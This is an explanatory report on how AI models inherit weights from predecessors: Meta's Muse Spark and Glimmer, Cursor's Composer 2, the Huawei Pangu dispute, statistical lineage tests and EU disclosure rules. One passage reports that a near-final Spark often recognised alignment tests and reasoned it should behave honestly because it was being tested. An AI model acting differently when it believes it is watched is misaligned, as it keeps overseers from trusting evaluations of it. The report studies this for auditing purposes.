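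The dates in the Spark summary conflict. Meta gives 8 April 2026 as the day it placed the model on the market, but says the training data runs up to June, which is too late for a model released in April. Meta updated the summary in July. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing models on two Namibian languages, dates the release of Muse Spark 1.1 to the same month. The summary probably covers that version too, but it names the model only as "Muse Spark", although the template asks for version identifiers, such as "Llama 3.1-405B". Readers can't tell from the summary whether version 1.1 had more pretraining, new post-training or a different base.

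Nor can they tell whether Llama models wrote any of Spark's training text. Meta attributes its synthetic data to "a collection of generative AI models" and names none of them. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) scores this part of the summary at 16% for transparency and zero for usefulness. The same evaluation lists Spark as a "New model", which is a reading of Meta's paperwork and not a test of the weights. (Its notes also refer to the document as the summary for MAI Image 2, a Microsoft product.)

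### Muse Glimmer, a public student of a private model

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights for home computers, and disclosed that it had distilled Glimmer from Spark. Meta recorded Spark's 256 highest-scoring candidates for each next token while Spark was still in pretraining, so Glimmer's pretraining teacher was an unfinished Spark that outsiders have never seen. For the first 95% of Glimmer's pretraining, Meta trained it only to match those records. The records leave out all the less likely tokens, which biases what the student learns, so Meta used the real next tokens for the last 5%.

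A student can match its teacher's scores token by token only if their vocabularies correspond. Glimmer uses Llama 4's tokenizer, so Spark very likely does too, despite the rebuilt stack. That would remove one obstacle to reusing Llama 4's weights but, as with Olmo 3, a shared tokenizer isn't evidence of shared weights.

Glimmer's other similarities to existing models are no more conclusive. It is 6,656 units wide, the same as a Llama 1 model from 2023, and Sebastian Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* describes its design as similar to that of Google's Gemma models. Its text network probably started from random values. Its image encoder, which has about 1.8 billion weights (6% of the total), must have come from an earlier run, because Meta kept it frozen throughout Glimmer's training.

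Meta continued to use Spark as Glimmer's teacher in post-training. It trained Glimmer on Spark's successful answers from several reinforcement-learning runs, including answers from intermediate checkpoints, and later used on-policy distillation, as DeepSeek did for V4. To train Glimmer to be discreet with personal information, Meta gave Spark detailed instructions on what to share and recorded its behaviour. It then deleted the instructions before training Glimmer on the recordings, so Glimmer learned the behaviour without them.

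Meta discarded examples that revealed the teacher's identity, but Spark has traits that such a filter would miss. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that a near-final version of Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. Spark often identified scenarios as alignment tests and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Meta also removed "fourth-wall" breaks from Glimmer's synthetic examples, which may have eliminated some of this reasoning, but auditors would still have good reason to check Glimmer for it.

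Meta used Glimmer's relationship to Muse Spark 1.0 in its own risk assessment. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, reports tests of Glimmer's chemical and biological knowledge. For cyberattacks and loss of control, Meta inferred a rating of "moderate or lower" because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating. This inference makes sense for skills such as hacking. It is less convincing for loss of control, which also depends on a model's tendencies, and these can be worse in a weaker model than in its teacher.

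On the day it released Glimmer, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Outsiders could use those weights to test whether Spark descends from Llama 4, but they would still not have the earlier Spark checkpoints Meta used to teach Glimmer.

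## How outsiders detect a shared base: Cursor, Huawei and the weight tests

Meta disclosed that it had pruned the small Llama 3.2 models from Llama 3.1. When a developer doesn't disclose this, outsiders have to infer it from whatever evidence they can get. In March 2026, they needed only one line of network traffic to identify the base of a coding model from the American company Cursor. A July 2025 claim about a model from the Chinese technology company Huawei was based on statistics computed from public weights, and Huawei rejected the claim.

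### Composer 2 and the model ID

Cursor sells a code editor with AI built in. When it launched its Composer 2 model, the announcement left out that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer using the name Fynn found this out within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a debugging program and reading the ID of the model it requested:

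`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere is the company behind Cursor. In the model ID, "k2p5" is K2.5, "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, and the numbers are probably a date and a training step. An engineer can type anything into an ID, but Cursor had no obvious reason to put another company's product name on its own model. A senior Moonshot employee also pointed to the similarity between the two models' tokenizers.

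Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi in the launch post, according to Dataconomy. Some Moonshot employees had publicly questioned whether Cursor had permission to use the model, but later deleted their posts. Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor on 20 March (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Moonshot said Kimi K2.5 was the foundation for Composer 2, and that Cursor used it through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

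Fynn had concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". This identified the base correctly but left out a stage of training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a large, mostly code dataset, first at sequence lengths of 32,000 tokens and then at 256,000, followed by a short round of training on worked examples. Reinforcement learning came next and updated all of the model's weights. Cursor also added some new layers, initialized with random values, to help the model produce text faster.

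Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, Kimi, and the rest from Cursor's own training. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If Cursor counted Kimi's compute the same way both times, its own training grew from about three times Kimi's compute to about 5.7 times.

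Compute shares are a poor measure of how much of the old model remains. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempted solutions for each weight update, and generating them uses compute. So three quarters of the compute could have changed the model a great deal or fairly little. Either way, Composer 2's main network started from Kimi's weights.

Cursor was more open about Composer 2.5. In its announcement, Cursor named the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as the base and said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok.

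### Huawei's Pangu and a statistic with no error rate

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which allowed critics to examine them directly. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) claimed that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from Alibaba. The paper lists six authors and no institution, only a group called the Honest AGI Community and a shared email address.

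Each layer of these networks has four matrices of attention weights, called query, key, value and output, which control how the model relates each token to the others. Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of each matrix, which measures how widely its numbers are spread around their average. Plotting these values layer by layer gives four curves per model, one for each type of matrix. The researchers rescaled each curve to the same average and spread, then calculated the correlation between the matching curves of two models. A correlation of 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

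| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also examined models with known parents. NVIDIA's Nemotron version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same curves as its parent, and Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba upcycled from a small dense model, still strongly resembled that model. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, also looked alike in Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B.

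Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu Pro MoE, denied the claim. It said it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips and had not built it by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code, which is different from copying weights. The Pangu developers replied on GitHub that the method was unscientific and also produced high scores for other pairs of models.

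That objection is serious. Cases with known parents show that related models can score high, but an accusation also requires knowing how often unrelated models do. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, many of which share a model, and correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Yoon and colleagues give no false-positive rate for a score of 0.927. Each curve also has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance or because two teams used similar training methods.

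The standard deviation also discards nearly all the information in a matrix. Reordering the matrix's numbers doesn't change the standard deviation, so two matrices could match perfectly on this measure even if none of their corresponding weights were alike.

The score is still unusual enough to justify a better test, which is possible because Huawei published the weights. But Yoon and colleagues also accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report and suggested that the model's main contributors probably knew, and no statistic computed from weights could establish either claim. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) cites their paper alongside other fingerprinting methods, but the citation doesn't settle whether they were right about Pangu.

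### Why shuffling a network gives a valid test

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that compare individual parts of two networks. In the simpler version, the false-positive rate is known in advance.

The test's null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, which holds if the models started from separate random values. The weights can be independent even if the models trained on the same text or one was distilled from the other. The test therefore covers only inherited weights, not the other two channels of inheritance, synthetic data and graders.

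The test relies on the arbitrary order of the hidden units in a feed-forward layer. Every such layer contains thousands of these units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights, and combines their results. Swapping units 7 and 4,000, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output exactly the same. A unit's position in the order depends only on the random values it started with.

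Standard training methods treat all units alike, however they are numbered, so shuffling the units before training gives the same result as shuffling them the same way afterwards. Each shuffled copy of a finished model is therefore as likely an outcome of training as the original, and an investigator can produce thousands of copies without another training run.

Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves the units in their places. Unit 7 of the child still resembles unit 7 of the parent, and shuffling one of the models destroys that match. The basic test uses this as follows:

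1. Measure how similar model A's weights are to model B's, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, say 99 times.
4. Find where the original similarity ranks among all 100 results.

If the models are independent, B contains no information about how A's units happen to be numbered. The original is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and the chance that it comes first is exactly 1 in 100. That chance is the p-value. In general, with T shuffles, it is

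p = (1 + the number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

with ties broken at random. An investigator who makes an accusation only when p is 0.01 or less will wrongly accuse 1% of independent pairs on average. The result doesn't depend on what either model trained on, and only A has to have been trained in a way that treats its units alike. A developer can therefore test a rival's model against its own without trusting the rival's account of the training.

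The Pangu statistic has no such guarantee because Yoon and colleagues had no set of equally likely Pangus to compare with the real one.

Ninety-nine shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.01, and a much smaller one would take an enormous number of shuffles. Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut. For each layer, they pair every unit in A with a different unit in B so that the total similarity is as high as possible. In related models, unit 7 mostly pairs with unit 7 and unit 8 with unit 8. In independent models, the pairing is a random shuffle. They measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

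r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of hidden units in the layer, and d is the difference between a unit's number in A and its partner's number in B. If every unit's partner has the same number, every d is zero and r is 1. For random pairings, r is usually close to zero. A standard formula converts r into a p-value, and the last step combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

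### What the tests found

Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-weight Llama. The tests identified all 69 pairs that share an ancestor, including those involving Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 through an intermediate programming model. By their count, the programming and mathematics training together added 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2's own training used. Finding no misses in 69 pairs is compatible with a true miss rate of around 4%, and because the same models appear in several pairs, the result is less conclusive than 69 separate trials would be.

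The table shows some results from the faster test.

| Pair | p-value | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 1 7B | 0.60 | No sign of shared weights |
| Llama 2 7B and Llemma 7B | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Shared ancestry |
| Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 | No sign of shared weights |
| Llama 2 70B and Miqu 70B | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Shared ancestry |

The test confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares an ancestor with Meta's Llama 2. The tiny p-values are the smallest numbers the computer's number format can represent, so the true values may be even smaller.

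The two Llama results suggest that Meta trained each generation from scratch. The test found no trace of Llama 1's weights in Llama 2 7B or of Llama 2's in Llama 3.1 70B, although most of the old weights would have fitted in the newer models. A high p-value can't prove independence, because enough further training might erase the evidence. This caveat applies more strongly to Llama 3.1, which trained on far more text than Llama 2.

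Someone who copies a model can also evade the simple test by rearranging the copy's hidden units, which hides the match without changing the model's output. And the test can't compare layers with different numbers of units. Zhu and colleagues built a second test for these cases.

In the feed-forward layers of most current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and up weights. The second test runs the same text through both models and records the output each unit produces with each set. It then pairs units across the models twice, once by their gate outputs and once by their up outputs. There is no reason for the two pairings to agree if the models are unrelated. They should agree if the models are related, even if someone has reordered the units, because a unit's gate and up weights have to move together for the network to keep working.

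This test has no proven false-positive rate, so the researchers checked its behaviour on known cases. Across 141 independent pairs, its scores were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. Every related pair among the 21 models scored at the lower limit of the computer's number format. The researchers also trained two networks from separate random starts, using the same data and nearly identical methods, and compared them at four points in training. The second test's lowest score in those comparisons was 0.027, so an investigator using the common threshold of 0.05 would have wrongly called the two networks related. A much stricter threshold is needed, and the gap between the scores of related and unrelated pairs leaves plenty of room for one.

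Llama 3.2 3B was a harder case because Meta had retrained it heavily after pruning it from Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model has 32 blocks and the smaller has 28, each with one feed-forward layer. Zhu and colleagues compared all 896 pairs of blocks between the two models and counted scores below 0.0001 as matches. If the scores behave like p-values, chance alone would produce about 0.09 false matches across those comparisons. The matches showed which blocks of the 8B model Meta had probably used to initialize each block of the 3B model. Zhu and colleagues did the same for Llama 3.2 1B.

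Even after all that retraining, they could still recognise the inherited weights and see how Meta had narrowed the layers from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192. In the first layer, the surviving units came from across the whole original layer rather than from its first 8,192 positions.

The second test can also detect when a model has inherited only some of its weights. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a different architecture from Mistral 7B, but a layer-by-layer comparison indicated that the two share an embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, and some attention weights.

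None of these tests shows which model came first or distinguishes a parent and child from two siblings of an unpublished parent, so investigators need release dates or documents to work out the direction. The second test survived attempts to disguise individual layers, but someone determined to hide a model's origin might find another disguise that works. A match is strong evidence of shared weights, but the absence of one is weaker evidence against them, especially when the developer had a reason to hide the connection.

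### Testing a model through its outputs

The weights of most leading commercial models are private, so outsiders can't run any of these tests on them. An alternative is to compare the probabilities two models assign to the next token in the same text, but this failed when Zhu and colleagues tried it as a baseline. CodeLlama, a programming model descended from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the independently trained Llama 1 did. Models trained separately on similar text learn to make similar predictions, while specialised training can make a model's predictions diverge from those of the model it was built on.

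Nikolic and colleagues (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, deal with this by adding control models. They send many prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a group of unrelated models, and count how often the suspect chooses the same next token as each of the others. If, for example, it agrees with the possible parent on 70% of prompts and with no control on more than 50%, a statistical test checks whether the gap is too large to be luck, with a correction for multiple comparisons.

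On two collections with over 600 models between them, they report precision of 90–95% and recall of 80–90%, meaning that 5–10% of the pairs the test flagged were false alarms and it missed 10–20% of the real descendants. That is accurate enough to help decide which models to investigate, but not to accuse a company of lying. The largest models tested had about 4 billion weights, far fewer than Composer 2's trillion or so. The controls also have to be well chosen. If the suspect was distilled from the possible parent and the controls weren't, a high rate of agreement could come from the distillation.

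A developer can make copying easier to detect by training a model, before release, to answer a secret prompt with a secret phrase. If another company's product later gives the same answer, that is good evidence of copying, but further training may remove the phrase. The test also can't be used on the many models released without such a phrase.

### Tokenizers, cutoffs and other weak signs

For closed models, people usually rely on clues anyone can observe. A tokenizer is one of the easier things to identify because providers charge by the token. A researcher can send many odd pieces of text and compare the token counts with those of known tokenizers. A match shows that two models split text the same way. This clue pointed to the right base for Composer 2, but it doesn't prove that two models share weights. Olmo 3, for example, uses OLMo 2's tokenizer and apparently none of its weights.

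A different tokenizer doesn't rule out inheritance either. Pangu's differs from Qwen's, and Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had given random starting values to the tokens that didn't match. That is technically possible, so the tokenizer difference did little to support or weaken their case.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data appears to end. Continued pretraining can make the cutoff later without a new base, as it apparently did for DeepSeek-V3.1, though people often read a later cutoff as a sign of one. A new base can also have an old cutoff if the developer trains it from scratch on old text. If a product searches the web, its answers may cover events missing from the model's weights, which makes the cutoff seem later than it is.

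Speed and price are even weaker evidence of a shared base. Cursor sells two versions of Composer 2.5 that perform equally well, according to The Decoder. The standard version costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and the faster one costs six times as much, at $3 and $15. Anyone judging ancestry by speed and price would have guessed that these were different models. Better chips, lighter server loads and extra layers like the ones Cursor added can speed up an existing model, and a company can change its prices without changing the model.

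Two models can share quirks without sharing weights. They may use the same odd phrase, make the same mistake or claim to come from the same company because synthetic data, graders or crawled web pages passed on the habit. Quirks can also first appear late in training. During Cursor's reinforcement learning, Composer 2 began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor responds to such habits by adding new rewards. If outsiders had seen those comments, they might have wrongly attributed the habit to Kimi.

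People who look for resemblances also tend to remember the ones they find. Some striking coincidences are bound to appear among dozens of models and thousands of answers, and a screenshot of two matching answers doesn't show how many pairs didn't match. Even several matching clues may be weak evidence, since they can have a single cause. A company that reuses its tokenizer, training text and servers could produce two models with the same token counts, cutoff, speed and characteristic phrases, even if it trained the second one from scratch.

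## The EU rule that asks developers to name a model's predecessors

Outsiders struggle to infer from tokenizers and prices whether a model was built from an earlier one, which its developer could disclose in one line. The EU's AI Act comes closer than most laws to requiring that disclosure. Under Article 53(1)(d), every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. The company must use a European Commission form that includes an entry called "Model dependencies".

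The rule is mainly about training data and has only one line on a model's predecessors. The Commission wants copyright holders to be able to find out whether a developer used their work, and it also mentions researchers, competing businesses and people whose personal data ended up in training.

### The form and its deadlines

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025) sets out a form in three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and its model and gives the rough size of the training data. The second covers the sources: public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. Developers must include data from every stage of training, and those that give their models away must also publish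 a summary.

Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish the summary by the day they put a model on the EU market. For models that were on the market before that date, they have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Several large developers published little in the year before enforcement. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. In December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) noted that neither company had published a meaningful summary for these models, nor had the French company Mistral for its new 3-series.

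### What "already placed on the Union market" leaves out

If a developer made its model by fine-tuning or otherwise modifying general-purpose models "already placed on the Union market", it has to name those models in the dependencies line and link to their summaries, where these exist.

As with Muse Spark, the condition about the market leaves out any checkpoint that a company keeps to itself. Suppose the company behind the imaginary Heron models sells Heron 1 and Heron 2 in the EU but never releases their shared base model. When it launches Heron 1, it can answer "none" because nothing earlier is on the market. Heron 1 is on sale by the time Heron 2 appears, but the company can truthfully answer "none" again because it made Heron 2 by post-training the unreleased base, not by modifying Heron 1. Heron 2.1 started from random weights, so the answer for it is also "none". Customers who read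 all three summaries can't tell that the first two models share a base and the third doesn't.

This reading of the text doesn't imply that any developer has arranged its releases to take advantage of it. The Commission could take a stricter view, for example that selling Heron 1 put its base on the market in another form, a question the notice doesn't address.

The narrow wording makes sense if the line is meant to help readers find data. If the older model is on the market, its own summary should list the older training data, and the link leads readers to it. If it isn't, the developer has to list that data in the new model's summary, because the summary covers training from the beginning. On paper, a copyright holder therefore loses no information, but someone tracing the weights does, because the new summary doesn't have to name an older model that isn't on the market.

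The Commission requires more disclosure about synthetic data. Developers have to name any general-purpose models on the market whose outputs they trained on directly, and describe any other models they used this way, including their own unreleased ones. This covers distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning, but not models that only clean or label data, so Meta's use of Llama 2 to choose web pages for Llama 3 would probably not count. It is a little odd that a developer has to describe an unreleased model that generated some of the training examples, but not one that supplied all of the starting weights. The Commission says it asks about synthetic data to protect copyright holders' rights and to stop developers from getting around the form's other questions about data.

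Little else on the form helps identify a model's predecessors. Developers report the amount of training text in one of three bands, the highest being anything over 10 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 (14.8 trillion) and V3.2 (roughly 16.6 trillion) would both fall in that band, as would a model trained from scratch on 30 trillion.

### When a successor counts as the same model

A developer also has to decide whether a successor is a new model. The Commission addresses this in separate guidelines from July 2025. Under paragraph 22, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the same company later does to the model, before or after release, is part of that lifecycle and does not create a new model. Under this rule, DeepSeek's "N/A" for V3.2 could be correct. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they give the interpretation that will guide enforcement, according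 to the European Commission's web page introducing them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Points 28 to 30 of the notice set out what happens to the summary in each case:

- Point 28 concerns a company that modifies someone else's model so much that it becomes the provider of the result. It has to name the original, and its summary can be limited to the data it added.
- Point 29 concerns a company that trains its own marketed model further. If the new data makes the existing summary out of date, the company updates it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.
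- Point 30 allows several models or versions to share a summary if its contents would be identical for all of them, provided the summary names each one. If the contents differ and the versions come from one model already on the EU market, each version's summary can be limited to the added data, with a reference and link to the original.

Point 30 could reveal some shared ancestry that the dependencies line misses. If Heron 1 and Heron 2 are versions of one model, the company might list them together in a single summary, and readers would see from the names that they are related. But the two versions probably had different post-training data, so their summaries would differ. It is also unclear whether a company has to refer to the original if it writes a full summary for each version, or only if it takes the shortcut of describing the added data.

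Under a rough test in the guidelines, another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is normally one third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or one third of 10²⁵ if the original is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

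Cursor says its own training for Composer 2 used about three times the compute behind Kimi K2.5, which is nine times the one-third threshold. If both models are on the EU market, Cursor has to publish a summary for Composer 2 and name Kimi in it. A company that makes a change below the threshold doesn't become a provider, so it doesn't have to publish a summary or name the model it started from. The threshold doesn't apply when a company further trains its own model, which paragraph 22 treats as part of the same lifecycle however much compute it takes.

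### How developers fill in the line

Microsoft has volunteered more than the wording required. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) covers a programming model, and the company published similar documents for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and their common ancestor, MAI-Thinking-1. The ancestor was the last of the four to reach the EU market:

| Model | On the EU market from | Answer under "Model dependencies" |
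|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 2 June 2026 | "MAI-Thinking-1 (coming soon to the EU)" |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | 27 July 2026 | "MAI-Code-1-Flash, which is based on MAI-Thinking-1" |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 11 August 2026 | "MAI-Thinking-1, MAI-Code-1-Flash" |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 12 August 2026 | "N/A" |

On 2 June, Microsoft could have left out MAI-Thinking-1 because it wasn't yet on the EU market. A company that followed the wording exactly would have answered "N/A", and European customers could not have learned from that line that the model had a parent.

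The exact parent of MAI-Code-1-Flash may be a model that Microsoft has never released. Microsoft says MAI-Code-1-Flash inherits data from "the MAI-Thinking-1 base", and elsewhere it calls internal base checkpoints of MAI-Thinking-1 "MAI-Base-1". If MAI-Code-1-Flash started from one of those checkpoints, it and MAI-Thinking-1 are siblings, like Heron 1 and Heron 2. The answer for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is also unclear, because it lists two models without giving their order. Microsoft could have continued training MAI-Code-1-Flash, or returned to the older base and used MAI-Code-1-Flash in some other way.

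Microsoft (2025) published a data summary for MAI-DS-R1, its adaptation of DeepSeek's R1, that has no dependencies line and doesn't mention DeepSeek. It lists only the data Microsoft added, about 110,000 examples on safety and refusals and 350,000 multilingual ones. It also describes text as "not part of the training data". Microsoft names DeepSeek-R1 as the base in the model card instead.

Leaving out DeepSeek was probably lawful. Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April 2025, so even if it has to publish a summary, the deadline is August 2027. It may never have to publish one, because the modification was so small. Even if the training examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, one pass through them would be 4.6 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the tokens used in R1's pretraining.

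Mistral lists Mistral Small 3.1, released in March 2025, as the dependency of both Ministral 3 8B and Ministral 3 3B. The form doesn't require Mistral to say whether it pruned the older model, fine-tuned it or did something else. There may not be a summary to link to either, because Mistral Small 3.1 is old enough for the 2027 deadline. *Mistral Large 3.0*, on Mistral AI's website, uses a clearer format for a different family, with a "Model Lifecycle" table that lists the base and instruct models as separate entries.

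The Chinese company MiniMax (2026) answers "None." for its M3 model. Readers can't tell from this whether M3 started from random weights or from a checkpoint never sold in the EU, or whether MiniMax regards it as a continuation of an older model's lifecycle.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) answers "N/A" on the dependencies line for all four versions of Apertus 1.5. But the model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, describes them as the result of "continued pretraining of Apertus 1.0". The developers released Apertus 1.0 in September 2025 with its own public summary, as AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026) records. Taken literally, the dependencies line should therefore name Apertus 1.0.

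The lifecycle rule is the most likely justification. The new document is labelled version 1.5 of the summary, as if it were an update, and its total of 17 trillion tokens matches the 70-billion-weight model's training across both releases. Both models had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the developers added 2 trillion for that model and 4 trillion for the smaller one. If compute grew in proportion to tokens, the added training used about 13% and 27% as much compute as the original training. Both figures are below the one-third threshold, so another company doing the same work would not have had to provide a summary.

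The Apertus team publishes its weights and data sources and clearly isn't hiding the connection, yet it answered "N/A". The same answer from a more secretive developer is therefore poor evidence that a model was trained from scratch. Judging OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek also requires looking at their other statements.

### The AI Accountability Lab's grades

The AI Accountability Lab, a group at Trinity College Dublin, does much of the outside checking. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains its method. The lab splits the form into 242 checks, such as whether a developer gives its name and whether it gives contact details. An evaluator scores each check as 0, 0.5 or 1, and more important checks carry more weight. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a "transparency"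 score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a "usefulness" score. The lab averages these scores across eight sections and converts the results to letter grades.

In the first round, one person scored each summary and a second verified the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but the second person wasn't scoring independently, so this is weak evidence that another team would reach the same grades. The researchers also chose the scoring weights themselves. The grades are most useful for spotting large differences.

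By January 2026, the researchers had found only five documents to assess, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They weren't sure that one of the five, Microsoft's for Phi-4, was meant to be a public summary. Just after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 39 summaries, which typically received a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The lab's running list, which now includes September's GPT-6 Astra, shows 80 summaries found and 46 missing.

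The lab has graded 64 of the 80 summaries for transparency and usefulness. One summary from the small French developer Pleias got A+ for both, and Apertus 1.5 got B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. The large American developers did worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got C and D+. Google has 14 of the 46 models without a summary, far more than any other company.

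These grades are very weak evidence about lineage, because ancestry is a small part of the "general information" section, which counts for one eighth of each score. The lab also labels each model as new or fine-tuned but, as with Muse Spark, the label isn't reliable evidence that a model was trained from scratch. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) calls that model a "New model" despite its continued pretraining, and the lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) uses the same label even though that model's developer names a parent.

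The AI Accountability Lab has itself found the rules ambiguous. Blankvoort and colleagues understood Hugging Face's SmolLM3 to be a modified version of an earlier model that SmolLM3's summary didn't describe. They were unsure what the law required when the earlier model had no summary, so they didn't deduct points. The count of 46 missing summaries is also preliminary, partly because a model's ancestry can affect whether it needs its own summary. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepted that this could in theory be allowed if Sol were based on Luna. Without knowing the lineage, the lab couldn't tell whether OpenAI had omitted a required summary. It now plans to treat such models as separate.

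### What other disclosure rules add

The EU also has a confidential Model Documentation Form, which is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the act. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter keep a form for each model and give regulators the relevant parts on request. Its dependencies line also covers only models previously placed on the market. But the form requires a general description of the main stages of training, and a developer would find it hard to describe those honestly without mentioning that training began from an existing checkpoint. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can demand further information. Regulators may therefore learn about a shared base that the public summary leaves out, but customers and independent auditors won't unless the developer tells them.

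California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers have to publish a report when they release such a model, with details such as its intended uses and restrictions, and the largest companies also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to name the base model, but they have to count its original training run towards the threshold, along with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a developer spent 8 × 10²⁵ operations on an old base and 3 × 10²⁵ on post-training, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would put the new model over the threshold.

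New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also concentrates on safety plans and incident reports and doesn't require developers to publish a model's weight lineage. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered some models distilled from a frontier model, before amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from Stanford University, has no legal force but is broader than the EU rule. Its 2025 edition has 100 indicators, including one on model dependencies that isn't limited to models sold in the EU. The index also requires specific answers. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, for instance, includes a question about the five largest sources of user data from Mistral's own products. The report quotes a passage from Mistral's terms that explains when it may train on customers' data,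 and Mistral scored zero on the question. A developer that refuses to answer risks only points and some goodwill, but DeepSeek's confirmation that R1 began from V3-Base appears in a report from the same index.

### Is a parent's name a trade secret?

The AI Act calls on the Commission to take trade secrets into account, so developers filling in the Commission's form don't have to publish the exact mix of their data and can describe confidential private datasets in general terms.

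A developer could argue similarly for keeping its models' lineage secret. If a rival learned that three products came from one base, it could estimate how often the developer starts a new pretraining run and how much of its progress comes from post-training. The rival might then copy the cheaper strategy. Even revealing that an unreleased checkpoint exists could give away the developer's plans.

Naming a model's predecessor reveals much less than disclosing how it was trained. A rival who knows that MAI-Code-1-Flash came from MAI-Thinking-1 still doesn't know which data Microsoft chose or how it trained either model. The Commission already requires some information about unreleased models that generate synthetic data, so it evidently doesn't regard the existence of an internal model as too sensitive to disclose. Microsoft's example supports this argument only partly, because the company announced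 both models on the same day, so naming MAI-Thinking-1 revealed no secret.

A narrower disclosure would avoid most of the problem. The Commission could require developers to state whether a model started from existing weights and, if so, which of their products on sale started from the same weights. Developers could keep the checkpoint's name, date and training data confidential. They would still reveal something about their strategy, but auditors would know which products might share inherited faults.

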